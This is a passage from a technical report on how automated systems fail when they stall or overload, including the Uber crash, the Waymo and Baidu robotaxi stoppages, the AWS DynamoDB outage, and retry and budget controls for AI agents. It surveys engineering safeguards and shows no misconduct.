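Investigations of fatal crashes usually include the timings that public accounts of runaway agents leave out, and some companies have published detailed timelines of their own failures. While a stalled agent may run up a bill, a moving car whose software hasn't settled on an action keeps moving, and a stationary one blocks part of the road.

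### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's decisions from the car's records.

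| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
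| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car had enough time to stop when its radar first detected the pedestrian. It was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 40 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

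The software predicted an object's path using its tracking history (the record of its past positions) and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier history and began again. A single position doesn't show that someone is walking toward the car's lane, so the software treated the object as stationary or assumed it would follow its lane. The software was repeating work, because it had already collected the positions that showed her crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

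At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it detected an emergency. It then began "action suppression", a built-in one-second delay during which it would not brake. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, and the person in the driver's seat could take over. The software did not warn that person when the delay began.

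When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to use maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Instead, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

### What else caused the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had looked down toward a phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software kept changing its classification. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

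According to the NTSB, the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak supervision of operators, who tend to pay less attention as they get used to automation. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

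After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how the company's driverless taxis responded. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

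In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed around noon and caused no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars that had asked for confirmation waited until somebody replied, so some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the others, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this figure appears to be the number of stops, misread as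 the number of cars. Only 829 Waymos were in the area during those hours, so there were about two stops per car.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That can be enough on an ordinary day, but a moderate rise in requests can cause long delays. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute there is almost no wait, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes.

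Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This fits Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than the shortage of operators alone would have. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could.

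Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not give numbers.

### More stoppages in 2026

The largest comparable failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. It affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, many of which stopped in the middle of roads, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China then suspended new robotaxi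 licences.

A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a rule that made the cars stop on the spot when they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly returned in August. If it is correct, the Wuhan cars had no remote help, while the San Francisco cars received help too slowly.

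Waymo's cars also got stuck again in November. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service in San Francisco. As Waymo expands to more cities, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

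### When stopping is a safe fallback

Stopping is an attractive fallback because a stationary car can't run into anyone. It works well if the car can reach the side of the road, or if it stops briefly and others can pass. Stopping in a fast lane is much more dangerous. The same Chinese commentary describes several rear-end collisions in Wuhan and passengers stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, although the police reported no injuries.

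Stopping can also harm people far from the car. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. One of the fires was at the electrical substation where the blackout began. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. From July 2026, California law requires companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

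A driverless car that can't continue should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues that the industry's definition of this state is too loose, and he wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts. He would arguably class a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, as Level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over. Level 4 cars have to handle such situations themselves.

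The number of cars that stop together matters too. If cars needed help independently of one another, and each spent 1% of its time waiting for it, about eight of 829 would be waiting at any moment. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, and each stopped car makes it harder for the others to leave. A company that tests its fallback on one car at a time could miss this. According to the commentary, China's draft national standard requires cars to handle problems without remote help when that help fails.

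Making cars less hesitant also carries risks. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that all 4,488 Waymos had been recalled, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. There is no evidence that the changes after the blackout caused this, but cars that go too soon may need the opposite correction from cars that wait too long.

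### How Amazon's servers stopped making progress

The delays in San Francisco eased once Waymo suspended its service. In some systems, however, a backlog keeps itself going after the original problem has ended. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one such case at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, on 19 and 20 October 2025. No AI system was involved, but Amazon documented the mechanism in full, and the same thing could happen to a service that runs AI models.

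The outage began in a program that runs as several copies and updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the last one applied, but was then unusually delayed. By the time it applied its list, the check was out of date and the list replaced a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left the database with no addresses. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to the database failed.

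The DynamoDB failure then disrupted the system that starts new virtual machines for customers. A management program holds a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually timed out. Virtual machines already running kept working, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

1. At 2:25 a.m. the database was available again, and the management program began to set up new leases.
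2. There were so many servers that the work on a lease often took longer than the time allowed for it.
3. Each time this happened, the program added another attempt to the queue.
4. The extra attempts kept the program busy, so more leases timed out before it could finish them.

AWS calls the result "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, they began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected machines that ran the program. The restarts emptied the machines' queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

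Further backlogs delayed the recovery. The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines had fallen behind, so some machines started without a working connection. Some healthy equipment then failed automatic health checks, which took it out of service and put it back when it passed the next check. This added to the load on the checking system, and engineers eventually turned off the automatic removals. The database had been unreachable for just over two and a half hours, but new virtual machines did not start normally again until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database came back.

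### A backlog that never clears

AWS does not give the number of servers or the length of the timeouts, but a smaller example shows how repeated requests can keep a server overloaded. Suppose a server handles 100 jobs a second in the order they arrive. After an outage, 5,000 jobs arrive at once. Each has a 10-second timeout, after which the caller sends a new copy. The server receives no signal that the old copy has expired, so it still processes it.

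In the first 10 seconds, the server finishes 1,000 jobs. The other 4,000 then expire, and their callers send 4,000 new copies, which join the back of the queue. The server needs 40 seconds to get through the expired jobs, but the new copies expire after 10 seconds.

| Seconds | Jobs processed | Jobs finished in time | Copies in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
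| 60 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 120 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 41,000 |

The server stays fully busy, but no job after the first 1,000 succeeds. It could finish all 5,000 in 50 seconds if it skipped expired copies. Emptying the queue and then admitting 1,000 jobs every 10 seconds would also work, and is close to what Amazon's engineers did. If the callers gave up after one attempt, 4,000 jobs would fail, but the server would be free again after 50 seconds.

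A slightly smaller backlog can let the server recover. With 1,900 jobs, 900 expire after the first 10 seconds. The server clears the expired copies in nine seconds, then has one second to finish 100 of the new ones before they expire. That leaves 800 jobs. The next two rounds leave 600 and then 200, and every job is done after 44 seconds. With 2,000 jobs, the server finishes the last expired copy just as all the new ones expire, so it never catches up.

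### Research on metastable failures

Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, described this kind of failure in general terms. A trigger, such as a brief outage or a rush of requests, overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. They argue that engineers should treat the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. The overloaded state is itself fairly stable, and the system usually needs a large cut in load or some other outside action to leave it. Despite the shared name, this has little to do with the metastable circuits described earlier, which hover between two values.

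In Amazon's case, the loss of the database was the trigger, and the repeated lease attempts were the loop. In the example with 100 jobs a second, the loop is the callers sending new copies. Systems often run close to such a tipping point because this uses their hardware efficiently, and nothing looks wrong until a trigger occurs.

Huang and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of these failures. The researchers also attributed at least four of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages over a decade to metastable failures. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these counts can't establish how often metastable failures happen, but they make it unlikely that Amazon's 2025 outage was a freak event.

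Waymo's backlog is harder to classify. A waiting robotaxi blocks traffic and may cause other cars to ask for help, which is a kind of feedback loop. But Waymo has not said publicly whether requests expired or cars resent them, so there is no good evidence that its operators spent time on requests that no longer mattered.

### Apollo 11's overloaded computer

A computer can also recover from an overload by itself. On 20 July 1969, as Apollo 11 descended toward the Moon, the lander's guidance computer raised five alarms, coded 1201 and 1202, within about five minutes. The alarms meant it had run out of the memory areas it needed to start another job.

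The cause was an electrical mismatch involving a radar that the crew did not need for landing. The mismatch sent the computer up to 12,800 meaningless pulses a second. Counting each one took 11.7 microseconds, so the pulses could use up 15% of the computer's time. The main navigation and guidance job started every two seconds. With less time available, one run sometimes had not finished when the next was due, and the unfinished runs continued to occupy memory.

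The programmers had prepared for overloads, though they had not predicted this one. When the memory ran out, the computer cleared all its current jobs and restarted its software. It then resumed the essential jobs, including navigation and engine control, from their saved progress and dropped less important ones, such as a display that the astronaut Buzz Aldrin had requested. The restart also removed the unfinished runs, much as Amazon's engineers cleared their queues, but it took moments and nobody had to intervene.

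Flight controllers in Houston told the crew to continue because the alarms were intermittent and the computer was still guiding the lander. The method worked partly because the overload was modest. If the pulses had taken half of the computer's time, it would not have had enough left for even the essential jobs. The method also depended on the programmers knowing every job in advance and deciding before the flight which ones the lander could do without.

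## Limits that keep one program from taking over shared hardware

Unlike Apollo 11's programmers, someone who runs a shared server usually hosts programs that other people wrote, and can't tell in advance which will get stuck. The operating system therefore limits how much of the hardware each program can use, whatever the program is doing.

On Linux, which runs most servers, administrators can set these limits on a control group, which is a set of processes, or running programs. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2* that a new process joins the same group as the process that started it, so a runaway program can't exceed its limits by starting copies of itself. The limits are off until someone sets them.

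### Shares, caps and reservations

A *fair share* divides the processor among the programs that have work to do. Linux gives each group of programs a weight, 100 by default. If two busy groups have weights of 100 and 300, they get 25% and 75% of the time. If the larger group has nothing to run, the other can use all of it. A *hard cap* limits a group to a fixed amount of time in each period, normally 100 milliseconds. A group with a cap of 25 milliseconds gets at most a quarter of one processor, even if the rest is idle.

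A fair share protects other programs from a runaway one without wasting capacity, but it doesn't limit how much the runaway program uses in total. On a machine that is otherwise idle overnight, a program stuck in a loop could use the whole processor until morning. A hard cap would prevent that, but it would also slow down a program that is working properly on an idle machine.

A *reservation* guarantees processor time as well as limiting it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes the method. Suppose a runaway task has a reservation of 20 milliseconds in every 100:

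1. At the start of a period, the task has 20 milliseconds of running time.
2. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, subtracts the time that the task uses.
3. When none is left, the scheduler suspends the task until the period ends.
4. The task then gets another 20 milliseconds.

The task runs for at most 12 seconds in each minute, or 20% of one processor, even if it could use more. The system can guarantee reserved time only if it refuses reservations it can't honour. Six reservations of this size would need 120% of a processor, so the system would have to refuse at least one. An optional setting lets a task run during time that other tasks have reserved but aren't using.

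### Why memory limits end in a refusal or a kill

Linux can suspend a task for 80 milliseconds and then continue it with nothing lost. It can't take back memory as easily, because the program may still need the data in it. If a group of processes uses too much memory, Linux can discard copies of files that are also on disk, or move some data to disk. If that doesn't free enough, it has to refuse the request for more memory or kill a process.

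Linux therefore has two memory limits for a group of processes. Above the "high" limit, it slows the processes and frees what memory it can, but never kills them. This gives an outside program time to grant more memory or end the job. At the "max" limit, it kills a process if it can't free enough memory. The other processes may then keep running without one they depended on, unless the administrator has chosen to end the whole group.

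The number of processes needs its own limit because a "fork bomb", a program that endlessly starts copies of itself, can use up the available process numbers before it reaches its memory limit. Once a group of processes reaches its process limit, Linux blocks new ones but leaves the existing ones running.

A stalled program may stay within all these limits, so engineers use a *watchdog timer* to catch it. The program has to reset the timer regularly, and if the timer runs out, the watchdog restarts the program or the whole machine. But if the program is stuck in a loop that includes the reset, the timer never runs out, so the program should reset it only after finishing a piece of work.

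Google warns that a watchdog may also crash a server that is only short of processor time. The other servers then get more work and may crash too. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second may not recover until the load drops to about 1,000.

### Dividing processors and memory together

Fair sharing is harder when users need different mixes of processors and memory. Suppose a machine has 18 processors and 36 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's jobs needs one processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs two processors and 1 gigabyte. If each user gets half the machine, A runs out of memory after four jobs and B runs out of processors after four.

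In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a better rule, called dominant resource fairness. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of, which is memory for A and processors for B. The system gives each user the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

| | Jobs | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 6 | 6 (33%) | 24 GB (67%) | 67% |
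| User B | 6 | 12 (67%) | 6 GB (17%) | 67% |

Each user can now run six jobs instead of four. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because if A claimed to need 6 gigabytes per job, A's dominant share would rise faster and A would get only four jobs.

### Agents that need memory in bursts

This calculation assumes that each job's needs are known and steady, which is not true of agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, using two models. The agent's own software used about 185 megabytes of memory. Tools such as test suites added bursts of memory use that usually lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 megabytes but peaked at 4,060.

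Any fixed memory limit therefore works poorly. If each agent can use 2 to 4 gigabytes, a machine with 128 gigabytes has room for only 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of the capacity of its 24 processor cores. A limit near the average memory use would make room for many more agents, but some would be killed as soon as they ran a large test.

Repeated work makes the memory limit even harder to choose, because memory left occupied by earlier runs of a test could push a later run past a limit that was high enough for the first. In 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Rerunning tests is often a sensible way to fix code, but some repeats left memory occupied, up to 502 megabytes in the worst case.

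Killing an agent also loses a lot of work. Setting up the agent and its environment took 31% to 48% of total time, and a new run may not follow the same path. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions. Zheng and colleagues argue that nobody can save an agent's context partway through. That seems too strong, since an application that stores the messages elsewhere could recover part of the work.

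Zheng and colleagues built a controller that puts each tool call in a separate control group, so that a limit can apply to a test suite without affecting the agent that started it. When memory runs short, the controller slows low-priority work. They tested it by replaying the recorded memory use of three runs, which together needed about 1,233 megabytes, with a combined limit of 1,100 megabytes. Linux killed one of the runs without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer.

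This was a small test with no live agents. Slowing also works only if a program soon releases memory. If all three programs had reached their peaks and stayed there, the controller would have prevented a kill only by causing a stall.

### Fair queues for language models

A language-model server works on several requests at once, and each one occupies graphics memory until its answer is complete. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, a user who sends many requests with long answers can fill that memory and make everyone else wait. Providers often limit the number of requests per minute, but such a limit counts a 200-token request the same as a 2,000-token one. It also restricts users even when the server has spare capacity.

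Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a fair share measured in tokens, called the virtual token counter. In their tests, an output token counted twice as much as an input token, because the model has to write output one token at a time. The method works as follows:

1. Each user has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the server has room, it takes the oldest request from the waiting user with the lowest counter.
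3. It immediately adds the request's input tokens to that user's counter.
4. It adds two to the counter for every output token as the model writes it.
5. When a user who had nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest among the users already waiting.

The server doesn't need to know in advance how long an answer will be, because the counter rises as the model writes. The last step prevents users from saving up credit while away and taking over the server when they return.

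Suppose two users always have requests waiting, all with 100-token prompts. One wants answers of 1,000 tokens and the other wants answers of 100. Each long request adds 2,100 to the first user's counter and each short request adds 300 to the second user's, so the server completes about seven short requests for every long one.

Sheng and colleagues proved that the difference in service between two users who always have requests waiting stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues. In their main set-up, the server could hold 10,000 tokens in memory, so the limit was 2 × 2 × 10,000 = 40,000 on the counters' scale, or 20,000 output tokens. No method that keeps the server busy and never interrupts an answer can guarantee a difference smaller than half this limit.

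They tested the method on ten minutes of traffic based on the logs of a public chatbot site. The traffic came from 27 clients, a few of which sent far more requests than the others. The table's measure of unevenness is based on how much less service each client got than the best-served one.

| Method | Average unevenness | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
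| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |
| Virtual token counter | 252 | 779 |

The strictest request limit shared the server most evenly among clients, but it cut the server's output by more than half. The token counter reduced unevenness by 42% compared with first come, first served, without reducing output. Under the token counter, only clients that sent more than their share had long delays.

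Like any fair-sharing method, the counter lets a runaway agent use all the idle capacity. It also never interrupts an answer, so a model stuck in a repetition loop keeps generating text until it reaches its token limit. *Equinox* (2025) criticizes token counting because equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of hardware, and proposes separate counters for what users experience and what the hardware does.

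An operator can also divide the graphics processor itself. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits some of the company's processors into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. This isolates users well, but each user's share is fixed, so one user can't borrow a part that another has left idle.

### Turning work away

Even with fair sharing, a server has to refuse some requests if they keep arriving faster than it can handle them, and it should do so early. Google gives the example of a server whose queue can hold ten requests for each thread. If each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, one that joins the back of a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of threads.

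A limit for each client can confine the damage from a single fault. In the earlier example with 1,000 threads, 5% of requests hung and 80.4% failed. Suppose all the hanging requests came from one client, and the server let no client occupy more than 25% of its threads. The hanging requests would fill 250 threads, leaving 750 for the healthy requests, which need only 95 and would all succeed.

Such limits don't have to leave much capacity idle. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a service with 10,000 processors whose four largest customers have quotas that add up to 13,000. This works as long as they don't all reach their quotas at the same time. When the service runs short, it rejects less important work first, such as batch jobs that can wait for hours.

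Refusing a request also takes some work, and for a simple lookup it can take almost as much as answering. Google therefore has the callers hold back some of their own requests. Each caller counts its requests over the last two minutes and how many of them the server accepted. It then drops a new request, without sending it, with probability

max(0, (requests − 2 × accepted) / (requests + 1)).

If the server accepted 300 of the last 1,000 requests, the caller drops about 40% of new ones.

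An accepted request should carry its deadline. If server A allows 30 seconds and spends 7 before calling server B, it should give B 23 seconds. If B then spends 4 before calling C, C gets 19. In the earlier example, C would have dropped the job at once because its two seconds had passed, instead of working for up to 15 seconds on an answer that nobody would read. A server that gives up on a request should also cancel any work it has passed to other servers. Google makes an exception for work that takes a lot of computing and saves its progress, where the server should write the next checkpoint before it checks the deadline.

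Agents need the same kind of limits at each level. AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* recommends maximum running times for the whole workflow and for each function it calls. It also recommends alerting someone when timeouts recur and cleaning up after sessions that time out. Without the clean-up, a timeout could stop an agent but leave its rented machines running.

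### Keeping retries under control

Programs often retry refused requests. The usual way to limit these retries is *backoff*, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. But callers that fail at the same time and wait equally long also retry at the same time. Adding a random delay, called *jitter*, spreads out their retries. In the earlier example, 5,000 jobs overwhelmed a server that could handle 100 a second. If each caller waited a random time of up to 60 seconds before retrying, about 83 would arrive per second, which the server could handle if it had no other work.

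Backoff spreads retries out, but there may still be too many of them. Google allows three attempts per request, which can almost triple the traffic in a severe overload. It therefore stops a client from retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests, which limits traffic to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries. By default, Amazon's software for calling its cloud services combines a similar quota with backoff and jitter, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*.

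A limit on attempts doesn't stop retries from multiplying across layers, as they did in the earlier database example. With three attempts at each of three layers, one request can still lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls at the bottom. The Amazon Builders' Library gives a figure of 243 for five layers. If only one layer retries, the bottom receives at most three calls.

For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at a single point, though retrying at the top layer can waste work that the lower layers had already finished. Google retries only in the layer directly above the one that refused. If the retry fails, that layer sends the layer above it an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry".

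A *circuit breaker* goes further and stops all calls to a service once too many have failed. After a pause, it typically lets a few calls through to test whether the service has recovered. This protects a failing service well and saves callers from waiting for it. But the Amazon Builders' Library warns that suddenly switching between allowing calls and blocking them all is difficult to test and can make recovery much slower. Amazon prefers a retry quota, which still lets every first attempt through.

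None of this makes it safe to repeat an action that may already have worked. Amazon's service for renting machines lets the caller attach a token to a request, so that resending the request with the same token doesn't start more machines. This would help an agent that resubmits a failed request, as the agent that scanned DN42 did, but only if it reuses the token.

### Limits that cause retries

A badly chosen limit can create the overload it was meant to prevent. The reservation of 20 milliseconds in every 100 stretches a 12-second job to about a minute. If the job also has a 10-second timeout, it gets only two seconds of computing before it ends. Each retry fails the same way, although each limit might look reasonable on its own.

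A timeout can also be too close to the normal response time. Amazon often decides what share of healthy requests it will accept cutting off by mistake, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout so that the other 99.9% finish in time. Suppose a service typically replies in 20 milliseconds and 99.9% of replies arrive within 22. With a 22-millisecond timeout, a slowdown of three milliseconds would make most requests fail. If callers make three attempts, the service would then get almost three times as many requests when it is already slow. Amazon adds some extra time to the timeout in such cases.

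Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that limiting requests only at the entrance to a system may protect one component but overload another.

A timeout that normally works can fail when conditions change. One Amazon team set a limit of about 20 milliseconds and saw a few timeouts each time it released new software. The limit included the time to open a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds but was needed only when a server started. The team first allowed more time for new connections, and later had each server open its connections before receiving traffic.

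## Tests of budget limits on agents

An operating system can limit the processor time and memory an agent uses on one machine, but the agent's model calls run on a provider's hardware, and the owner sees only the bill. Spending therefore needs its own limit, and how well that limit works depends largely on when it counts spending.

### Alerts, counts and reservations

Suppose an agent has a $10 limit, has spent $9 and is about to make a call that will cost $3. If the program only alerts the owner to how much the agent has spent, this call and later ones still go ahead. If the program adds up spending after each call, this call goes through, the total reaches $12 and the program blocks the next one. If the program reserves the most a call could cost before starting it, it blocks this call because only $1 is left.

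Many tools count a call's cost afterwards because nobody knows the exact amount until the model finishes writing. Ye and Tan point out that counting afterwards can't stop a single expensive call from going over budget, though it does stop a loop. If each call in the loop costs 5 cents, the agent overspends by less than 5 cents.

Khan tested five existing tools on a retry loop from the catalogue of overruns, with a cap of 2 cents. All five overspent in 30 of 30 runs. Two add up spending after each call. The other three limit the number of steps or turns, which controls cost poorly. In a test with a smaller cap, spending under such limits reached about 14 times the cap. Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, never overspent.

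The 30 runs were almost identical because the model ran at temperature 0, so they amount to little more than one observation. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at four temperatures, in which the library never overspent and never wrongly refused a call. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimates did as well as the library.

### Two helpers with ten dollars

A simple counter can fail when several helper agents share a budget. If helpers A and B both read a balance of $10 and then each start an $8 call, they spend $16 in total.

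Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step happens first. Amazon's 2025 outage began with a similar mistake, when a program acted on a check that was already out of date.

Reserving first prevents the race, as long as the program checks the balance and deducts the money in one step that no other helper can interrupt. Helper A reserves $8, which leaves $2, so the program refuses B. If A's call costs only $5, the program returns the other $3, and B has $5 available. Splitting the budget also prevents the race, but with $5 each, neither helper can start an $8 call, even though there was enough money for one.

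Khan ran this test with three helpers at once, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The table lists amounts in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, and the program had estimated 31.

| Method | Cap | Helpers that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, unsynchronised | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter, locked reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
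| Split budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A third disciplined version, a locked counter written in another programming language, also never exceeded its cap of 60. But staying under the cap sometimes meant getting less work done. The locked counter allowed only one call because it reserved 31 for each, and two reservations would have exceeded the cap, although two calls would have used only 46. The split budget gave each helper 20, less than a call needed, so it passed the test without doing any work.

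The unsynchronised counter did not overspend when the cap was 69 or more, because all three calls fitted within it. A fault like this can go unnoticed until someone lowers the cap or adds a fourth helper.

Khan wrote the library in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice. A correct lock gives the same protection, but a programmer has to remember to write it. Most of the agent projects in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such check.

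### What a reservation ties up

Reserving too much money for each call leaves some of the budget unused. If a call costs 50 cents and the program reserves $2.50 for it, an agent with less than $2.50 left has to stop. Four helpers making calls at the same time would reserve an entire $10 budget but spend only $2.

Khan's default method typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. In one trial with a 5-cent cap, it completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. An adaptive estimate typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, a delay that is serious for a system with a two-second deadline, though small for an agent that works for an hour.

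A reservation also works only if its upper bound covers everything the provider bills. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover, and that these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text, so a call could cost far more than the program reserved. This problem may be less widespread than Khan suggests, since OpenAI's output limit, described earlier, covers both the reasoning and the answer. Where the output limit excludes reasoning, the owner can set the provider's separate reasoning limit and add that amount to every reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation, whether or not the model uses them.

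The program also relies on the provider's report of what each call used. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true usage, and 666 went over the cap. The average overrun across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the balance against the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%.

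### Dividing a budget among helpers

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts sets budget rules for a parent agent that delegates work to helpers. The helpers' budgets may not add up to more than the parent's, and a helper that delegates further must stay within its own share. The parent keeps 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises, then divides the rest either equally, by expected difficulty or by request. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three helpers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. If the first helper uses only 25,000, the other 15,000 return to a shared pool.

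In a test on 50 research topics, the helpers' budgets never added up to more than the total. This shows that the program divided the tokens correctly, but not that each helper stayed within its share. One helper with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. The 10,000 tokens held back in the example above would not have covered the extra 16,000.

The best-known result, a 90% reduction in tokens, comes from a test on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

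| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Agents told their remaining budget | Yes | No |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

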